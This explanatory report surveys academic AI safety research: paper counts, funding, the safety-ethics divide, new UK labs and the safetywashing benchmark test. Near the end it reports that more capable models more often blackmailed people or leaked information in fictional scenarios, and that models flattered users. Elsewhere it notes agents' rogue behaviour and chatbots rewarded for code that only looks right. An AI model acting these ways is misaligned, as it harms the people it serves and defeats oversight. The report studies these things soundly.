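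False positives can also make growth look smaller than it is. If the true number of safety papers doubled to 4,000, the same classifier would flag 8,400 papers, a rise of only 25 per cent.

The keyword filter in *Mind the Gap!* caught 90.67 per cent of the safety papers in a hand-labelled set of 225, but had a false-positive rate of 41.3 per cent. The rate in the full collection must have been much lower, because only about 12 per cent of all papers passed the filters for safety or ethics. Even so, a language model then rejected nearly half of those that passed, so a count based on keywords alone would have been almost twice as large.

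### From the narrow definition to the broad one

The share of papers that count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. In Silva's data, the conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers in the narrow sense in 2025, or 6.4 per cent of all papers, and 1,213 on ethics, mostly fairness and privacy. A broad definition that includes both raises the share to 12.4 per cent, and adding general research on reliability would raise it further. In 2020 the share was 0.5 per cent on the narrow definition and 5.1 per cent on the broad one, so by 2025 it had grown about thirteenfold on the narrow definition but only about two and a half times on the broad one.

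The definitions also pick out different papers. When Silva applied the narrower scheme to 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had classed as safety, only 27.3 per cent still counted. Most of the others were classed as reliability or general machine learning.

A stricter definition of safety would leave very few papers. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training make up 72 per cent of Silva's safety papers. Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about scheming and deception, controlling untrustworthy models, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Company laboratories and nonprofits do a lot of that work and often publish it outside conferences, so the count reflects what gets into conferences more than how much of the work exists.

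| Papers covered | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | Broad, without most privacy research | About 3% |
| Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Broad, without ethics | 2.8% |
| Ten conferences, 2025 | Narrow | 6.4% |
| Ten conferences, 2025 | Narrow, plus ethics | 12.4% |
| ICLR and ICML, 2026 | Narrow | 8.3% |
| Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Only control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 0.04% |

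The estimated share of safety research depends about as much on which papers are counted as on how safety is defined. ETO's total includes a huge number of papers that apply AI to medicine, engineering and other fields, where few authors would have reason to study safety. The conference figures are the better guide for a machine learning department.

### Who writes the papers?

Of these counts, ETO's list of the ten most prolific organisations comes closest to showing how safety papers divide between universities, companies and nonprofits. Eight are universities or public research bodies, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles and Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. The other two are companies, with 363 and 326. The more prolific company's articles averaged about 200 citations each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's, so article counts probably understate the companies' influence.

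*How much of ML research is about AI safety* checks research papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. Of these organisations, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme led the most papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's figure is somewhat inflated because the classifier used a looser standard for crediting organisations that were not companies. Google DeepMind has at least one affiliated author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so company researchers evidently co-author many papers that other people lead.

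The papers' acknowledgements give some evidence on whether donors built the field. Open Philanthropy is the most often credited donor, appearing in 120 of roughly 2,300 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. But about 95 per cent of the papers do not credit Open Philanthropy. The share of safety papers with a link to a listed organisation or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16 per cent, in 2026.

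Most of the recent growth therefore came from researchers with no visible tie to the specialist organisations or their donors. The search missed some links, and acknowledgements don't record indirect effects, such as a professor becoming interested in safety at a donor-funded workshop. Still, these figures give little reason to think that safety grants directly paid for most of the increase.

### The divide between safety and ethics research

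Safety and ethics researchers publish at many of the same conferences but seldom work together. *Mind the Gap!* found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations among people with at least two relevant papers stayed within one field. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the study shuffled the field labels at random.

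Some of the study's other evidence is weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, which the study treats as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure is still 52.9 per cent with random labels, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network. Just over half of the authors had also used terms from both fields' keyword lists, which doesn't fit well with the idea of two separate groups.

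*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 AI safety and ethics papers on how much each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. The model found little of either in 95.4 per cent of the papers. Only 59 did both, and many of those were about whose values an AI system should follow. Another 32 engaged with the other field mainly to reject its position, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do this.

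Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which is more than their measurements show. A paper on making a robot explore safely has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination. But some gaps are harder to excuse. Silva found that 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts, and that no safety abstract names Black communities. Several papers show that filters for toxic language, a standard safety measure, treat speakers of African American English unfairly, but the papers present it as an ethics problem.

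Silva's definition classifies most work on social bias as ethics, so the definition itself produces part of this result. To avoid this problem, Silva also recorded the vocabulary of 254 papers about race, whichever field they were in. Only three described racial harm as a safety issue.

### Conferences, posts and courses

AI safety has little academic infrastructure of its own. ETO found no authoritative journal for it and no safety category in the leading research repositories, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference, which published its second volume of proceedings in 2026, but the conference deliberately covers both safety and ethics.

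Safety researchers mostly publish at general conferences. In Silva's data, 97.1 per cent of safety papers appeared at the big machine learning and language processing conferences, and publishing there helps researchers in the academic job market. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence made room for safety at its conference in stages. It hosted a workshop on AI safety in 2019, added a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and had one on alignment in 2025. Papers in a track go through the conference's own review and appear in its proceedings, while a workshop lasts about a day and may not be repeated.

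Universities have also begun to train people in AI safety. In 2019, King's College London and Imperial College London opened a publicly funded doctoral centre in "safe and trusted" AI, which defined safety broadly. Harvard's computer science programme offered a course on AI safety in 2025.

Faculty posts are harder to count than papers because universities and institutes usually advertise for a broad field, as the ELLIS Institute Tübingen did. Searching job titles for "AI safety" would miss safety researchers hired this way. A better method would be to check each year how many professors in a fixed list of departments had recently published safety papers.

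### Do AI researchers want more safety research?

Most AI researchers say they worry about AI's risks, but few name the most extreme ones as their main worry. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the newest large survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and 7.6 per cent responded. They analysed 4,260 replies, 77 per cent of them from people at universities or research organisations. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent alignment and control. More named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and hype (5 per cent). The share naming existential risk was similar in universities and industry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

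O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that extreme risks get. That is a fair point about public debate, but answers to the question are weak evidence about research priorities. Someone who worries most about fake videos could easily want more work on alignment too. Malicious use, bias and unreliable answers also count as safety problems on the broad definition. AI systems have also improved a great deal since mid-2024.

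Other surveys included direct questions about how much priority safety research should have. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, about 70 per cent of respondents thought it should have a higher priority. The survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those invited. In the 2022 round, which had 738 respondents and a response rate of 17 per cent, the figure was 69 per cent, up from 49 per cent in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68 per cent, from a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers with a response rate of about 17 per cent.

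O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the Expert Survey because it is run by an organisation concerned with existential risk and asks researchers to estimate the probability of events such as human extinction. That objection is stronger against the forecasts than against a simple question about priorities. Low response rates are a problem for all these surveys, since people who care about AI's effects on society may be more willing to answer.

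In 2023, about 70 per cent of respondents wanted more safety research, but 1.5 per cent of papers in Silva's ten conferences were about safety in the narrow sense. The two figures are compatible, because a researcher can think safety research is important and still expect somebody else to do it, especially if changing subject would mean losing citations or a grant.

Support among researchers was already 68 per cent in 2019 and had hardly changed by 2023, while most of the growth in papers came afterwards. A change in researchers' opinions is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the growth. By 2024 researchers could test powerful language models directly, more money and jobs were available, and students were asking to work on safety, so people who had long approved of the subject had better reasons to take it up.

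## Where does safety work conflict with an institute's capability agenda?

Most academics who take up AI safety work in departments and institutes that mainly try to make AI more capable. The two kinds of research compete there for money, posts and computing, though some projects serve both aims. The conflict is clearest over the institute's purpose. Safety groups probably lose more computing and staff to companies and nonprofits than to their own colleagues.

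### Mission: two new British labs

On 23 June 2026 the British government announced two university labs that will share up to £60 million over six years. Jakob Foerster of Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which includes researchers at University College London (UCL) and Imperial College London. David Barber of UCL leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), with partners at Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh.

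The plans described for SOFAIR and BOLD are nearly all capability research. The government wants the labs to make AI cheaper to run, more dependable and easier to adopt, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*. SOFAIR will design models for widely available hardware, possibly including ordinary consumer computers. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026), BOLD's researchers will look for ways to train AI without backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust a neural network's internal numbers. They will also build AI "co-scientists" that work with people, and robots that learn from limited data.

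Neither the department's announcement nor the one from UKRI, the labs' public funder, mentions AI safety. Oxford's mentions it only in passing, in the expectation that BOLD's systems will "operate safely and effectively in the real world" and in a list of the university's strengths. Some of the research would still count as safety work on the broad definition, since Barber wants to reduce inaccurate answers and BOLD hopes its training methods will make AI systems more stable. But the announcements describe no work on loss of control or catastrophic misuse.

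Safety became more prominent on 14 October, when Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, pledged computing that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had already disclosed rogue behaviour by their agents. In Nvidia's announcement, Foerster said that "AI safety as an afterthought is no longer appropriate". BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial will get an unspecified share of the computing, and most of it will go to other British safety researchers.

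As a research subject, safety looks like an addition to the labs' original plans. Press releases are an imperfect guide, because ministers wanted to talk about adoption and the labs' full proposals may say more about safety. Foerster can also reasonably reply that someone inventing a new way to train AI can build in human oversight from the start, which should be easier than adding it to a finished system. In June he was already promising AI "better aligned with human needs", though that phrase could describe almost any useful product.

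The question is more pressing because BOLD plans to release its models' weights, the internal numbers that make up a trained model. Open weights let outside safety researchers examine a model closely, but nobody can recall a model after its release, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. None of the June announcements lists tests that a model must pass before release. The lab would probably have specified them if safety had been central to the design.

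Nvidia has pledged computing worth $50 million a year, while the two labs' government funding will average at most £10 million a year (about $13 million) in total. If the labs received a quarter of the computing, it would be worth about as much as their government funding. The computing is meant only for safety and security research, but Nvidia also says the labs' share will support "fundamental agentic foundation models", which could easily mean capability research. The programme will include research using Nvidia's own security software, and the company had yet to agree commercial terms with the cloud providers.

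UKRI still had some influence over the balance. It planned to give each lab about £8 million at first and release the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026, when it could have asked for a safety plan.

### Careers: what reviewers and committees reward

A postdoctoral researcher who wants a permanent job needs papers that reviewers and hiring committees value. Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied the values expressed in such papers by reading 100 of the most cited machine learning papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, reports that performance was a value in 87 per cent of them, efficiency in 73 per cent and novelty in 63 per cent. Only two mentioned possible negative impacts, and only one of those discussed them. Between the two periods, the share of papers with ties to companies nearly doubled to 79 per cent.

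*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes how such preferences sustain themselves. Researchers in a field that values performance choose projects that will improve it, and those projects shape what others do next. Companies already had an advantage. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that industry papers received significantly more citations than academic ones. A student whose method made a model safer but slightly less accurate would have found it harder to impress reviewers than one who set a new record.

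This evidence is now mostly historical. By 2026 about 8 per cent of papers at two leading machine learning conferences were about safety in the narrow sense. NeurIPS had also accepted Ren, Basart and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024), which criticises how safety researchers measure progress. A student whose safety project involves training models and comparing scores probably no longer has much career reason to avoid the subject.

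Incentives still discourage slower research. *Studying People to Study AI* reports a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviews with 17. The main obstacles to research with human participants were lack of time, money and access to participants, but many researchers also described tensions with their mentors and institutions. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". A study of whether people become dependent on chatbots can take a year, during which a colleague could test several models on existing benchmarks and publish two papers.

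The study recruited mainly through one safety and ethics conference, and people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in such research. It also did not examine hiring or promotion, where committees seldom explain their decisions. So there is better evidence of a career penalty for using particular methods than for working on safety in general.

Departments can also defend some of the old standards. A safety method that works on only one model, or that lacks quantitative evidence, may give its users false confidence. Reviewers who ask for better evidence help the field if they also accept interviews and experiments with people.

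### Computing and access to frontier models

Companies have far more computing power than universities. City AM's *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal* reports that in 2025 Nvidia and its partners, including Microsoft, planned to install 120,000 of Nvidia's newest chips in British data centres, as part of an investment of up to £11 billion. The government has promised computing "worth tens of millions of pounds" to BOLD and SOFAIR, which is less than 1 per cent of that amount. The Alignment Project offers up to £5 million in computing, an average of about £83,000 for each of its 60 projects.

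These figures are not quite comparable, because the data centres will serve many customers and £11 billion was the upper limit of a plan. Still, an academic group can't train a model like those that leading companies sell, so it can't test how a different training method would have changed one.

Money alone won't get academic institutes access to the most advanced models. Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 to work on alignment, expects some of these models to stay out of general use for long periods. It thinks companies may refuse to share them with outside researchers who lack strong security, and governments may sometimes have a say in who gets access. A university department with open buildings and many visitors would find such security expensive and unwelcome.

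Outsiders can still do a lot with models that companies offer online. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by an independent researcher, tested up to 22 models this way on four safety benchmarks. But companies can change a model without changing its web address, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the tests exactly. Researchers also see only the model's answers, which limits what they can learn about why it gave them.

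Much safety research doesn't need the largest models. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) suggest that mechanistic interpretability may suit universities particularly well, since researchers can improve its methods on smaller models and publish the results. However, findings from small models may not hold for large ones, and checking this requires access to large models that academics lack.

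Capability research could help safety research. If BOLD or SOFAIR finds a much cheaper way to train models, safety groups will be able to run experiments that they can't afford today. But training will also become cheaper for everyone else, including people who want a powerful model without safeguards. If some of an institute's computing is reserved for safety, as Nvidia says it will be, safety students at least won't have to compete for it with colleagues training larger models.

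### People: Resolution and the pull of nonprofits

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving's two main grants to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley totalled about $17.5 million over ten years, roughly a ninth as much.

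According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the nonprofit gets $108 million, and another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Resolution says its pay is "well above nonprofit and academic norms", though it can't match the equity that leading AI companies offer. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

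Other nonprofits are growing too. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in Berkeley, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It also advertises long-term positions, which few university safety groups can offer to researchers who aren't professors.

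It is less clear how many people universities are losing. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics, but he did so before Resolution existed, to join another alignment nonprofit, Timaeus. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Reflections on AISI* he says he left for family reasons and calls his job there his favourite to date.

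Irving's departure may still affect universities. He and several colleagues who also left came from the team that had run the Alignment Project. Their departures may help explain why the Security Institute did not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, but a change in budget or priorities could explain it equally well.

Donors have sensible reasons to prefer an organisation like Resolution. It can put mathematicians and engineers in one building to work on the same problem, whereas a university has to fit them into departments, teaching timetables and separate grants. Resolution's founders also think superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years, in which case a doctoral student who starts today might finish too late to help.

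Resolution depends on researchers trained elsewhere. It does not currently plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring, and admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers and leave fewer opportunities for beginners. Universities are the obvious place to train beginners. BOLD alone plans to start with 18 doctoral students and 12 fellows, though most will probably work on capability. When an experienced safety professor leaves, the department also loses the students that professor would have supervised over the next decade. Resolution could use some of its small budget for outside grants to pay for supervisors or postdoctoral posts at universities.

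Universities can also study what companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 per cent were about human feedback and 24 per cent were about mechanistic interpretability. Only one paper was about model organisms, two were about designing systems to be safe from the start, and none was mainly about risks from interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little commercial reason to do much more work on these three subjects.

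The count is more than two years old and leaves out unpublished work, so companies may have filled some of the gaps since. Publicly funded academics have started working on them. The Tübingen groups are making model organisms, and Zhijing Jin in Toronto studies how several AI agents behave together. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, works on safety by design. A department that can't outbid Resolution for an expert can still choose a subject with less competition.

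### Learning from human feedback

Some research advances safety and capability together. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots.

People first compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. A common formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

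chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that about 73 per cent of people would choose A. Finally, developers adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers.

Researchers first developed the method of training AI systems on human judgements to make them safer. People can often recognise bad behaviour even when they can't write a rule against it, so their judgements can teach a system things its designers would have left out. But people also prefer correct calculations, working code and clear summaries, so the same training can make a system more useful, which gives companies a commercial reason to pay for the research too.

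Training a chatbot on human ratings has an important weakness as a safety method. A person who can't find the error in a piece of code may rate it highly, which rewards the chatbot for code that only looks right. The problem grows as AI systems take on work that fewer people can check. Researchers are trying to improve the feedback, for instance by having two AI systems criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge. Success would make advanced AI easier to supervise, but it would also help developers train it to do harder tasks.

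An institute could accurately list such a project under either safety or capability. The label matters less than whether the project improves safety more than ordinary progress in AI would have.

### The safetywashing test

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability progress as safety progress. They devised a test for it based on models' benchmark results.

They began with 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and collected the results of 26 chat models. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate. A technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the 12 results that differed most between models:

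capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The measure, Spearman's correlation, runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If there are no ties, it is:

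correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That is high, considering that the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only about 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

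The table gives some of their results for chat models. Higher scores on every benchmark mean a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
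| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested were closely tied to capability. MT-Bench is one of them, so a developer could train a larger model, get a better score and advertise an advance in alignment. Greater capability does not make AI safer overall, because more capable models flattered users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

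The choice of calibration measure affects how closely the results track accuracy. Suppose one model is 90 per cent sure of its answers and right 90 per cent of the time, while another is 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, also rewards accuracy, so it is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second (lower is better). Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that compared only confidence with reliability had a correlation of 0.20.

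Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They think researchers may describe capability work as safety work to please grantmakers, so a university with a new safety fund could reasonably ask applicants to report this correlation too.

### Objections and later evidence

The test compares different models, but a safety researcher often wants to improve a single model. If a team makes a model more truthful without making it better at mathematics, that is progress, even though TruthfulQA scores are closely correlated with capability across models. Ren and colleagues recognise that researchers can hold the model constant, but say that they tend to stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular.

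The case against research on supervising advanced AI has a similar gap. QuALITY is a reading test, so capable models naturally do well on it. Researchers on supervision can use such tests to measure how much a method helps a person judge answers that they couldn't have checked alone. They care about that improvement, and the correlation between raw scores and model capability is little evidence of it.

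A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is useful either, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary of the paper, pointed out that correlations also leave out the size of the differences between models' scores. If every model scores between 70 and 71 per cent, nobody can use the benchmark to advertise a great advance, even if the scores closely track capability. The summary notes that correlations may change as models improve, and that truthfulness seemed less tied to scale in weaker models.

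It also advises safety researchers to leave highly correlated problems to capability researchers, since progress in AI should reduce them. This is good advice for many academics with little money. The advice is riskier when people will use a system before the problem has shrunk enough, or when a benchmark measures only the easy part of a problem.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 results support the view that capability and safety are separate, but not that one reliably harms the other. More capable models did better at ordinary customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60 among 20 models). They were also more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding such behaviour, among 21 models). In a larger sample of 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the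 relationship had really changed.

Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. The correlation between two of the safety benchmarks was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. Ren and colleagues used a larger sample of 26 chat models, but it is still small enough that their moderate correlations call for some caution.

A model can also appear safe because it is incapable. The AgentHarm benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails scores as safe. Of the 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B, a small one, had the best AgentHarm score, but on another benchmark it classified only 4 per cent of harmless records as harmless. This is the opposite of safetywashing, because a weak model appears safe and may become dangerous as it improves.

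*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than expected from general progress.

But a benchmark can pass the safetywashing test by being independent of capability and still miss the failures that would do the most harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for risks that researchers had already defined. About 79 per cent relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which count a rude remark and instructions for a weapon as equal failures unless someone weights them differently.

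### Partners, or cover?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that "AI capability and safety must advance together". He has a commercial interest in this view because Nvidia sells the chips that both kinds of research use, but people without that interest make the same argument. Resolution plans to have advanced models do a large part of its alignment research, which became realistic only when models got good at coding and mathematics. An institute that trains its own models can also let safety researchers change the training, while outsiders usually have to work with finished models. If BOLD's new learning methods succeed, the lab will be much better off having people who have studied how those methods fail.

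The opposing view is that a safety group makes the rest of an institute look more responsible than it is. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes must be safety research. The same can happen with institutions. A lab might spend a tenth of its budget on safety, mention that work in every grant application, and leave the rest of its research unchanged. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, and even if the safety researchers do excellent work.

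Independence also affects how safely researchers can criticise their institute's work. Resolution's founders decided against joining an AI company partly because "we might need to yell", which they thought would be easier from outside. A tenured professor can criticise a colleague's project fairly safely, but a postdoctoral researcher whose contract depends on the director is in a weaker position. People on such contracts do much of the safety work in universities.

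If safety researchers left these institutes in protest, the capability research would almost certainly continue, with fewer people nearby to notice its dangers. That is a strong reason to stay, but it would apply even if everyone ignored their advice. The better test is whether safety findings ever change what the institute does. BOLD will have an early chance to show that they do when it decides whether to release the weights of its first powerful model. It could publish the safety results beforehand and let the people who ran the tests delay the release.
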